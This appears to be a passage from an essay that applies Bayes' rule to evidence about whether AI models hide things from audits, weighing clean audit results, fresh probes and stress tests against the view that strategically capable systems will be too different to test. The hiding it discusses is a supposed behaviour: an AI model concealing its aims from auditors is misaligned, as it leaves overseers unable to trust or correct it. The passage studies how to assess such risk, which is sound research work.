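The possibility that models are hiding things undetected supports pessimists less than it might appear to. Someone who counts a caught model as evidence of hiding can't also count a clean result as evidence of skilful hiding, because if catching a model raises the probability of hiding, failing to catch one must lower it at least slightly. In the audit example, a clean result lowered the probability that a model was hiding something only slightly, from 10% to 9.1%.

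Others would give present evidence no weight, because they think a strategically capable system will be too different from anything tested so far. In terms of Bayes' rule, they claim that every likelihood ratio is exactly 1. That is nearly right for readings taken without pressure. It is much harder to defend for the fresh probes, because later systems will probably share a good deal with present ones, including layers that pass information along in vectors and training by small adjustments to weights.

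Doubt about whether evidence is relevant weakens it but doesn't cancel it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that strategic capability makes the fresh-probe result irrelevant, meaning the result would be equally likely (say 0.525) whether or not the claim is true. Averaging this with the original probabilities of 0.75 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false gives 0.64 and 0.41, so the result still raises the probability of the claim from 50% to 61%. Only someone certain that the result is irrelevant should leave the 50% unchanged. They would then also have to disregard the stress tests and the rise in control over written reasoning, which are among the best reasons for distrusting the clean results.
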